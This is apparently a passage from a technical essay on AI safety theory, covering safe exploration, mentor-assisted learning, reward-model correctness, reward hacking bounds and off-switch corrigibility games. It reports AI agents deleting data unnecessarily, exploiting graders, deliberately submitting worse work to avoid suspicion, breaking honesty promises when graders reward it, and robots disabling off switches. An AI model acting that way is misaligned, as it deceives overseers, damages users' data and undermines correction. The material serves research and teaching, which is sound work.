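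Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with two identical doors. One leads to a room that gives 1 point per step forever, and the other leads to a trap, a room that gives nothing. Neither room has an exit. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent ever takes the left door and $q$ the probability that it takes the right one. If the reward is on the left, the agent finds it with probability $p$ and enters the trap with probability $q$. If the rooms are swapped, it finds the reward with probability $q$ and enters the trap with probability $p$. To guarantee at least a 30% chance of finding the reward in either case, both $p$ and $q$ must be at least 0.3, so the risk of the trap is also at least 30%. An agent that is certain to avoid the trap in either case must stay in the corridor and never find the reward.

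More computing power or a better algorithm doesn't help, because nothing in the corridor distinguishes the doors. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Comparing the agent only with the best it could do from its current position avoids the problem, but an agent behind the wrong door then has no further regret, since nothing it does there makes any difference. Plaut and colleagues reasonably consider such a guarantee unsuitable for high-stakes uses.

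*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) puts safety ahead of reward. Moldovan and Abbeel point out that most physical systems would break before exploring much, so these systems are not ergodic, meaning that some of their states cannot be reached from others. Their algorithm restricts the agent to policies that preserve its ability to return. It explored simulated Martian terrain better than classical methods did, but it may miss the best policy, and in the corridor it would leave both doors shut.

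### What happens to an agent that tries everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that a very curious agent eventually meets disaster. They study asymptotically optimal agents, which must eventually perform as well as possible from their current position in any environment that a computer program could simulate. This requirement is weak because even an agent stuck in a trap can meet it.

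When an agent has stopped trying something, such as stepping off a ledge, some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but would give the maximum reward forever after one more try. An agent that must become optimal in every computable environment can't ignore this possibility, so it never stops trying things. If each try has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, the agent is certain to be destroyed eventually.

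The theorem states that, with probability 1, the agent is eventually either destroyed or incapacitated (no longer able to bring about its own destruction). It assumes that the real environment never offers nearly maximal reward forever, but the same result holds for the three main agents of this kind without that assumption.

The theorem does not specify when the disaster will happen, and it applies only to agents that must perform well in every computable environment. Cohen and colleagues note that AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under its beliefs, may stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worthwhile. A designer can likewise give up on optimality in some environments. The agent then needs another way to learn what untried actions would do.

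### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give the agent a mentor, a person or a trusted policy that can choose an action for it. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It ranks its models of the world by their probability given everything so far, and keeps the top ones until they cover a fraction β of its belief.
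2. It finds the policy with the best worst-case reward across those models.
3. It samples one model of the world and one of the mentor from its beliefs. If these suggest that the mentor would do better by a random margin, or if every policy has a worst case of zero, it lets the mentor act.

In the limit, the agent earns at least as much as the mentor, and the probability of asking falls to zero. It also rarely does anything unprecedented. For an event $E$ that has never happened, the probability that the agent ever causes it first is at most

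$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

Here $w_E$ is the agent's initial belief in a model that matches the real world until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until $E$ happens, the evidence fits this model as well as it fits the truth. If β is high enough, the model stays in the agent's set, so any action that would cause $E$ has a worst case of zero. With $w_E$ = 0.00001, keeping the risk below 1% requires β = 0.9999999. The designers don't have to describe or anticipate $E$.

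The theorem allows for worlds where rules change over time and other players adapt, so it is one of the few guarantees here that can hold in open-ended deployment. However, the agent's set of models must contain the true world, and a set broad enough to make that plausible is far too large to compute with. The theorem also does not protect against a catastrophe that the mentor causes. Cohen and Hutter do not prove a limit on how many questions the agent asks the mentor within a given time.

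*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) takes a similar approach by giving novelty a negative value, and it does prove rates of convergence. Its mentors only have to know one safe action in each situation, which is a much more realistic demand on a human supervisor than recognising every dangerous one.

### How many questions are enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell replace beliefs about whole worlds with a measure of similarity between situations. Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action $a$ in situation $x$, and let $m(x)$ be the mentor's action there. They assume that

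$$|\mu(x,m(x))-\mu(x,m(x'))|\leq L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert,$$

so advice from a similar situation $x'$ is nearly as good as advice for $x$ itself. The agent never observes μ and learns only from the mentor's answers.

Similarity alone is not enough. Suppose the situations are divided into 10,000 sections, and a coin toss in each decides which of two actions is correct. With $L=1$, a wrong action carries an average risk of only 0.000025. An agent that asks 1,000 questions over a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and gets about half of them wrong. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000, while the mentor's is 100%. Plaut and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls towards zero, the worst-case chance of catastrophe approaches 1.

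The mentor's policy must therefore also follow a pattern that the agent can learn. Plaut and colleagues assume that the policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. Their algorithm learns a policy from the mentor's answers and occasionally asks for help at random. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from any earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is considering.

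The 2025 follow-up by Plaut and colleagues extends this to earning reward in environments with traps. It compares the agent with a mentor starting from the same state, so an agent that takes the wrong door while the mentor takes the right one has a regret of $T-1$. For situations described by $n$ numbers, three quantities shrink roughly in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$: the share of steps on which the agent asks a question, the average reward lost per step, and the additional risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor. The table gives this factor for a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms.

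| Numbers describing a situation | $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ | Questions in a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 534,000 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 934,000 |

With ten numbers, the factor doesn't fall to 0.1 until the agent has taken $10^{22}$ steps. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so the theorem shows that learning safely is possible but would barely reduce a real supervisor's work. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

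The mentor must answer whenever the agent asks and must follow a fixed policy, though not necessarily the best one. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the guarantee limits the agent's chance of causing one to 5% plus the additional risk.

The similarity assumption can fail just as it did for the tray. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone will treat very different cases as alike. The agent needs exact distances between situations, though it doesn't need to know $L$ or how the situations are encoded. Having those distances amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

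Some of these guarantees still hold when an adversary chooses which situations the agent meets, so a new player who creates strange situations only makes the agent ask its mentor more questions. A change that the agent can't see is more dangerous. If someone wets cell 2 and the robot's description of the cell doesn't include moisture, the robot will treat the situation as familiar and follow old advice. A mentor who can see the water would now answer differently, so the theorem no longer applies, because it assumes that the mentor's policy is a fixed function of what the robot sees.

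### When there is nobody to ask

Liaw and Plaut replace the mentor with an option to do nothing, which always earns 0. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. They assume that the reward for acting changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between situations, and that acting earns a positive reward in one familiar situation. Over $T$ steps, their agent acts only within a distance of about $\ln T$ from that situation, and stops acting in any small region where the evidence shows that acting loses reward. For a million steps and $L=1$, the distance is about 14, so a single mistake loses at most about 14 times the largest possible gain.

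If the situations come independently from one fixed distribution, average regret falls towards zero. If they drift far from familiar ones, the agent does nothing, so it loses potential reward but stays safe. The limit on harm would no longer hold if losses jumped suddenly near a familiar situation. The method also requires that doing nothing is always safe. A robot arm that can stop meets this requirement, but a car on a motorway does not.

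Current language-model agents often act when they should stop. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examines 65 actions that an AI judge flagged as unsafe, including 17 that deleted data and 13 that destroyed databases. All 65 were unnecessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. In a test from *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instructions escalated from archiving one file to deleting an entire documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash deleted everything, including the archive it had just made, without asking for confirmation.

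*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) tests a safeguard for a robot whose plans come from a foundation model. The robot may take an irreversible action only if it knows that the action's preconditions are true. A looser rule, which blocks the action only when a precondition is known to be false, lets through actions whose preconditions nobody has checked. Even without deliberately introduced faults, only 48 of 1,938 plans with an irreversible action included a check beforehand. The strict rule let no hazardous action through, even when the experimenters corrupted every such plan or made every stored record false.

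This rule requires trustworthy sensors and a designer who has marked the irreversible actions and listed their preconditions. For deleting a folder, the precondition might be that a current backup exists. The strict rule does not apply to actions that nobody has marked as irreversible. It doesn't require the agent to learn from disasters or the planner to be reliable.

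## Judging whether a reward model will hold up in deployment

Most of the methods so far take the reward or the safety rule as given. But for a task such as "write a helpful answer", nobody can write the reward down as a formula. Developers instead train a reward model, a function that scores behaviour and stands in for what people want, and then train the agent to score well on it. When the scores are based on people's judgements, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

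A developer who calls a reward model correct may mean any of three things:

1. The data identify the reward. With enough data, every function that still fits would lead to the right behaviour.
2. The model is accurate. Its scores on test data are close to the true rewards.
3. Optimising it is safe. An agent that scores well on it behaves well.

Each claim can be true while the next is false.

### What the data leave open

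Suppose the designer of the nine-cell robot tries to speed up its learning by giving it 10 points whenever it enters cell 3, on the long route. The robot can now walk back and forth between cells 2 and 3, gaining 10 points and losing 2 on each round trip, and never reach the goal. The bonus becomes harmless if the designer subtracts 10 points each time the robot leaves cell 3.

Ng, Harada and Russell turned this idea into a general method in 1999, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, which must be zero where the trip ends, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole trip the additions cancel, apart from the first:

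$$\sum_t \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every policy gains or loses the same amount from a given starting state, so the best policies stay the best. The cancellation doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so the guarantee holds however the floor changes. But the guarantee does depend on where the trip ends, because a time limit that stops the trip in cell 3 would let the robot keep its 10 points.

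Other ambiguities are harmless only while the rules stay fixed. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which reward functions remain possible after infinite data of various kinds. Suppose the designer learns the reward by watching an expert, whose choices depend on the possible results of a move only through their average. A move east from cell 5 earns 50 points at the goal with probability 0.98 and nothing in the pit with probability 0.02, which averages 49. A learned reward of 40 for the goal and 490 for the slide into the pit gives the same average:

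$$0.98\times 40+0.02\times 490=49.$$

No number of demonstrations on this floor can distinguish the two functions, but the difference doesn't matter here because both lead to the same choices. If the chance of a slide rises to 5%, the short route is truly worth 0.95 × 50 − 2 = 45.5 points, less than the 46 for the long route, so the robot should go round. Under the learned reward, the short route is worth 60.5 points, so the robot goes across. That learned value keeps rising as the floor gets wetter.

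Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen for any data source with this ambiguity. For every action whose transition probabilities have changed, a reward function that fits the old data perfectly can have any average value at all under the new rules. The guarantee is void there, however small the change. (The problem disappears for rewards that depend only on the state and action and ignore where the move leads.)

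Capping the rewards helps, because a small change in the probabilities can do great damage only through extreme values like the 490. If the true and learned rewards both lie in a range of width $B$, and the probabilities move by a total variation distance of η, the gap between an action's average true and learned rewards can grow by at most $2B\eta$. With a range of 50 points and a change of 0.01, the gap grows by at most 1 point. The guarantee therefore weakens gradually as the probabilities change.

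Data from a second floor can remove the ambiguity. If the expert also demonstrates on a floor with a 3% chance of sliding, where the true average is 48.5, only the values 50 and 0 fit both averages.

Reward models for language models usually learn from comparisons, in which a person sees two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. The standard assumption is that the person picks the second with probability

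$$\frac{e^{\beta G_2}}{e^{\beta G_1}+e^{\beta G_2}},$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the total rewards and β measures how consistent the person is. The mistakes turn out to be informative. With β = 1, the person picks the better option 73% of the time when it is better by 1 point and 95% of the time when it is better by 3, so the error rate reveals the size of the gap. A person who never erred would reveal only the order, which is too little to choose between a safe option and a gamble.

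Unlimited noisy comparisons of possible stretches of behaviour determine every reward except those for transitions that cannot occur. Such data therefore support a guarantee that still holds when the floor gets wetter, which demonstrations do not. The guarantee does not cover a new door in the wall of cell 3, because nobody could have compared trips through a corridor that did not exist. Real data also do not meet the theorem's assumptions, because they are finite and people's mistakes do not follow the formula.

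### A small average error and a large loss

Suppose a reward model scores a cleaning robot at every step based on its camera image. In ordinary situations the true reward is 0.7 or 0.9, equally often, and the model scores both correctly. When the robot parks with its camera against a white wall, the model scores the image 1.0, as if it showed a spotless room, although the true reward is 0. This happened on one step in a million in the training data.

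The average error is 0.000001, and a test set of 10,000 random steps has a 99% chance of containing no such step. An agent that learns to maximise the score will still go to the wall and stay there. It then loses 0.9 per step compared with the best policy, which is 900,000 times the average error.

To get a bound on the loss, we need to compare where the data came from with where the agent goes. Let $D(s,a)$ be the share of the data that shows action $a$ in state $s$, and let ε be the average error on that data. Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$, the occupancy measure, be the share of steps on which policy π takes that action in that state. Suppose that for the best policy, and for every policy the optimiser might pick,

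$$\mu_\pi(s,a)\leq C\,D(s,a).$$

Then the reward model misjudges each of these policies by at most $C\varepsilon$ per step. At worst it overrates the policy that the optimiser picks by this much and underrates the best policy by the same amount, so

$$\text{regret per step}\leq 2C\varepsilon.$$

The coverage ratio $C$ determines how tightly a test result bounds regret. With $C=20$, the cleaning robot's regret could not exceed 0.00004. For a robot that can stay parked at the wall forever, $C$ is a million and the bound is 2, which is useless when rewards are between 0 and 1. If a policy can reach a situation that never occurred in the data, $C$ is infinite and the test error gives no bound on regret.

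Data spread evenly over nine cells and four actions keep $C$ at 36 or below. A language model that writes 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can produce about $10^{470}$ different texts. No data set comes close to covering them, so coverage has to come from restricting the policy.

The occupancy measure also depends on the building. In a new office with white corridors, the robot might face a blank wall on 1% of its steps. The coverage ratio would then be at least 10,000, even though the robot and its reward model are unchanged.

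### Rewards that no policy can exploit

The cleaning robot is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a proxy reward while doing badly on the true one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) examines when a proxy rules this out completely. It calls a proxy unhackable if no policy change that raises the expected proxy reward can lower the expected true reward.

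Suppose a robot can deliver to one of three rooms.

| | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Proxy reward | 10 | 2 | 0 |

The proxy ranks the rooms correctly, so it is unhackable over the three policies that always send the robot to the same room. If the robot may also toss a coin to choose between A and C, this new policy earns 5 on average on both rewards. Switching to it from always choosing room B raises the proxy reward from 2 to 5 but lowers the true reward from 6 to 5.

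Expected reward is linear in how often the robot visits each state, so mixtures like this one are nearly always available. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies that may randomise, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant or they are the same reward on different scales. For deterministic policies, or a finite set of randomised ones, other unhackable pairs always exist. This second result applies to a company choosing between five finished models, but not to training, which adjusts the probability of each action continuously.

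An unhackable proxy can also fail when the environment changes. If a faulty lift sends half of the trips for room A to room C, the policy "go to A" scores 5 on both rewards, the same as the coin toss. The guarantee then no longer holds, even though the robot still has only three policies and the proxy still ranks the rooms correctly.

### Staying close to known behaviour

Since developers can't build a perfect proxy, they usually keep the agent close to a base policy whose behaviour they already accept, such as the language model before reinforcement learning. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves a guarantee for this approach. It requires only that the proxy correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits, and the proxy can be arbitrarily wrong elsewhere. The paper defines reward hacking as occurring when an agent optimised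 for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" (Pan et al., 2022) includes a test in a traffic simulator where a few autonomous cars share the road with many human drivers. Under normal human driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy. But the cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway sped up while the cars on the ramps stopped completely.

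Let $r$ be the correlation, and measure the improvements over the base policy in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\;\geq\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),\qquad \chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}-1.$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is zero when the new policy visits everything as often as the base policy does, and grows as the two policies diverge. The bound works because the proxy can be written as $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder uncorrelated with it. A policy at divergence $\chi^2$ can raise the remainder's average by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so any proxy gain beyond the remainder's contribution must come from the true reward.

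With $r=0.9$ and $\chi^2=0.25$, a proxy gain of 0.5 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least 0.31. For the cleaning robot, $r$ is about 0.99995, which would look excellent in any evaluation. But parking at the wall has a $\chi^2$ of about a million, so the square-root term in the bound subtracts 10 standard deviations. The score rises by only 2 standard deviations, from an average of 0.8 to 1.0, so the bound allows a true loss of 8 standard deviations, which is exactly the loss when the true reward drops from 0.8 to 0.

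A developer can use the theorem as a check. If the right-hand side is above zero, the agent has provably improved on the base policy. Calculating it requires estimating $r$ by finding the true reward for a sample of the base policy's behaviour. Both $r$ and the visits are specific to one environment, so if the rules change, the developer has to measure them again before applying the theorem to the new setting. The theorem does not apply to a policy that does anything the base policy never does.

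RLHF usually penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which is the average, over the new policy's behaviour, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes that behaviour than the base policy did. This restricts rare behaviour much less. A limit of 1 on $\chi^2$ lets the cleaning robot spend at most 0.1% of its steps at the wall, while a limit of 1 on the KL divergence of its visits allows 9.5%. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the $\chi^2$ limit tightens much faster as the behaviour becomes rarer under the base policy. If the base policy faced the wall a thousand times less often, the $\chi^2$ limit would fall about thirtyfold, to 0.003%, while the KL limit would fall by less than half, to 5.9%.

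The penalty in RLHF also compares the policies' choices at each step, whereas the penalty in the theorem compares the states they reach. Laidlaw and colleagues simulate patients with diabetes under a policy that gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, because the proxy reward includes the cost of insulin. The small differences add up until glucose levels are far outside the healthy range. They prove that, in general, almost no form of penalty on individual choices can guarantee an improvement. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but not for an agent that uses tools over many steps.

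The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic control | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
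| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty did worse than the base policy in all five tests. The chi-squared penalty did better than the base policy every time, though in the pandemic simulation it captured only a small part of the possible gain. These results use the best penalty strength for each method, but a developer who cannot see the true reward would have to guess it. The chi-squared penalty on visits worked over a wider range of strengths, so a poor guess would do less harm.

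For the RLHF test, Laidlaw and colleagues followed an older set-up from Gao and colleagues in which a large reward model serves as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. They did not train a policy on the large model, because with enough optimisation the policy could hack that model too.

### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail completely if very large reward errors are not rare enough. Suppose a policy copies the base policy except on a small share $m$ of its outputs, where it picks responses the reward model overrates by at least $t$. Its score rises by at least $mt$, while its KL divergence depends on how rare such errors are under the base policy. The table compares a heavy tail, where an error above $t$ has probability $t^{-3}$, with a light one, where the probability is $e^{-t}$.

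| Error $t$ | Share of outputs $m$ | Extra score | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 0.01 | 100 | 0.22 | 100 |
| $10^8$ | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.0045 | 10,000 |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.00007 | 1,000,000 |

With the light tail, each extra point of score adds about one unit of divergence, so a penalty can restrain the policy. With the heavy tail, the score grows without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero, and the policy becomes almost identical to the base policy and no more useful. A chi-squared penalty would work in this example, since $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is already about 10,000 in the first row and then grows faster than the score.

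Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They think future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed error, because heavy tails are common in the real world. A developer can remove the tail by limiting scores to a fixed range, but that does not make a KL penalty safe. The cleaning robot's scores never exceed 1, and it could still spend nearly a tenth of its time at the wall while staying within the KL limit.

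### When the agent can reach its own reward

All these results assume that the reward model is a fixed function the agent cannot change. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists reward tampering (direct interference with the reward mechanism) separately from exploiting a poorly chosen measure. If the score is stored in a file the agent can edit, the agent can get the highest possible score by editing the file, which a well-behaved base policy never does. The coverage ratio is then infinite, and neither the chi-squared theorem nor any other guarantee in this section applies.

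Agents have already tried to exploit the automated graders that score their outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes several cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. Reading the answers doesn't change the reward function, but the score no longer measures the intended skill.

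Designers can enforce this assumption more easily than most. They can run the reward model on a machine the agent cannot reach, much as proof checking is kept separate in OEIS Open. The reward model has to stay separate from the agent for as long as anyone uses the scores, including during any training that continues after deployment.

### Agents that work for the grader

An agent can aim for the grader's approval without tampering with the reward channel. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking and measure it by how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeker behaves exactly like a model that follows their intentions. Demonstrations on a single floor are ambiguous in a similar way, and the ambiguity is harmless until conditions change.

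To separate the two, researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research changed what models believe. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers. One copy learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones, and the other learned the reverse. Comparing the code that the two copies then write shows whose preference the model follows.

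The method depends on the two parties having opposed preferences. In an earlier version, the documents described only one party's wishes. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must want it too, and adopted it. In tests on short Python tasks with opposed preferences, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models was trying to please.

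Højmark and colleagues then tested checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints sided with the grader more often as training went on, while their choices between the other parties changed comparatively little. In another test, a model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to be honest with its supervisor. The documents presented the leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewards.

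| Share of runs with a broken promise | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by almost 70 later. The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie, but their effect showed that its honesty depended on whether it expected honesty to be rewarded.

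Training on reward hacking had a similar effect. The open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour by 33 percentage points towards the grader's supposed preference, while a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points.

These results cover coding tasks and models without the safety training that a released product would have, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. They still undermine the common inference that an agent will behave well where nobody is grading it if it scored highly in training and the reward model was accurate on everything it did there. A reward-seeker would have earned the same score, and the approval it was pursuing is undefined once the grader is gone.

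### Why more varied training may not help

The usual way to correct an agent that has learned the wrong goal is to vary its training more. For example, an agent that learned to run to the right because the coin was always there will stop doing so once the coin's position varies in training. But this variation won't correct an agent that seeks reward itself and can work out what each new environment rewards.

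Variety could even make reward-seeking more likely. Reinforcement learning spreads any behaviour that correlates with high reward, even if the reward doesn't depend on it. In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gave each action a quality that determined the reward and a trait that did not. The trait became more common when it correlated positively with quality and less common when it correlated negatively. A trait that no action displayed could not spread.

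The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts such changes from how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning and how large its advantage is under the reward. This is more accurate than predicting from the starting frequency alone. In the simplest version, each update adds a fixed amount to the behaviour's log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of runs in which the behaviour occurs.

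Suppose a behaviour starts in 1 run in 10,000, a log-odds of −9.2, and training has enough updates to add 20. In a single environment, the behaviour ends up in nearly every run. If the same training is spread evenly over ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them gains 2 and ends up in about 0.07% of runs there. A strategy that helps in all ten and carries over fully between them still gains 20 and ends up in nearly every run in each. If it carries over at half strength, it gains 11 and ends up in 86% of runs.

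Reward-seeking, or working out what the grader will reward, is a strategy of this general kind. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a more detailed toy model, finds that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training becomes more diverse, and that enough diversity can make up for its being very rare at the start. The result holds only if reward-seeking improves performance on average and transfers between environments at least as well as the direct skills do. The essay warns against taking the details of the model too seriously. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, offers a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common, which researchers can use to test arguments like this one.

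The argument also applies to general strategies other than reward-seeking. A reader of the essay pointed out that arithmetic transfers well too, as does a sincere effort to do what the user asked. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* applies the reasoning to scheming, in which a model seeks reward only to serve a hidden long-term goal. That goal also applies everywhere, but it needs an extra piece of reasoning that training never uses and that might therefore weaken. Which general strategy prevails depends on how common each one is at the start and on how often pleasing the grader earns more reward than doing the job properly.

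A developer can therefore treat variety in the human comparisons differently from variety in the agent's environments. More varied comparisons improve the reward model's coverage, so the agent has fewer chances to gain by pleasing the grader. More varied environments scored by the same flawed grader may teach the agent to study the grader. Testing checkpoints with opposed beliefs during training would show whether this is happening. Nobody yet knows how hard the tendency is to remove. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, from the group that measured the tendency in o3, lists whether a reward-seeking model is harder to align as its first problem.

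## Checking guarantees that an agent can be switched off

If a reward model turns out to be wrong, people can still limit the damage by switching off the agent that learned from it. But an agent can rarely finish a task once it is off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down anyway. Soares and colleagues set out five requirements in 2015, which Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates. A corrigible agent:

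1. shuts down when someone presses the off button;
2. does not stop people from pressing it;
3. does not press it itself or get someone else to press it;
4. builds only sub-agents and successors that also respect shutdown commands;
5. otherwise pursues its ordinary goal.

The third requirement rules out some simple solutions. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses giving an AI the primary goal of being turned off. This removes its reason to resist shutdown, but could give it a reason to press the button or provoke people into pressing it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) instead adds a safety layer to an agent and proves that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile" universes. In a hostile universe, other forces may be strong enough to break the layer. A third approach makes the agent unsure what people want.

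### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study one robot, one human and one possible action. The action is worth $U$ to the human, who knows this value. The robot also wants to maximise $U$, but has only a probability distribution over it. It moves first and has three options:

- It can bypass the human and act, which earns $U$.
- It can switch itself off, which earns 0.
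- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, which earns $U$, or switches the robot off, which earns 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once earns 2 on average. A rational human allows the action only when it is good, so waiting earns an average of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the other options and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The human's decision gives the robot information about the sign of $U$ without any penalty for waiting, and such information cannot make a rational decision-maker worse off.

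The theorem holds only if the human's choice depends on $U$. If a chance event such as a lightning strike determined whether the robot was switched off, waiting would produce a mix of the results of acting and being off, so on average it couldn't beat the better of the two.

### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the human gives the wrong answer at rate $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting earns

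$$6(1-e)-4e=6-10e,$$

which beats acting as long as $e$ is below 0.4. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting earns 9 and waiting earns $9.5-10e$, so waiting pays only while $e$ is below 0.05. With equal stakes, the robot defers only to a human who is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

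The robot's behaviour changes abruptly as the human's error rate rises. At 60% confidence, it always waits for a human who errs 39% of the time and never waits for one who errs 41% of the time.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the calculation to any belief about $U$ and any pattern of human error. Let $p$ be the probability that the action is good, $G$ the average gain if it is, and $L$ the average loss if it isn't. Waiting then earns

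$$p\,(1-e_{\text{good}})\,G-(1-p)\,e_{\text{bad}}\,L,$$

where $e_{\text{good}}$ is the chance that the human blocks a good action and $e_{\text{bad}}$ the chance that she allows a bad one.

These two errors affect a confident robot differently. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that its action is good, and it gains 10 points if the action is good and loses 10 if it is bad. If a cautious supervisor blocks every bad action and 10% of the good ones, waiting for her decision is worth 8.55 points on average. Acting without her is worth 9, so the robot bypasses her. If a lax supervisor allows every good action and half of the bad ones, waiting is worth 9.25, so the robot lets her keep the off switch. The robot would also wait for the cautious supervisor if the possible loss were 100 points instead of 10, because acting without her would then be worth only 4.5.

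These comparisons all use the robot's own beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that an action is good, but such actions are good only 60% of the time, and the human errs 10% of the time. The robot expects 9 from acting and 8.5 from waiting, so it disables the switch. On average, acting actually earns 2 and waiting earns 5. The guarantee therefore fails for an overconfident robot, the kind people most need to be able to stop. A robot that keeps learning may also grow more confident during deployment, and so tolerate fewer human errors.

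Asking must also carry little or no penalty. At 95% confidence, even a perfect supervisor adds only 0.5 points, so the robot has no reason to ask if the delay loses it more than that.

### When each side has its own information

The human in the original game knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which type of code it has. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

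| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

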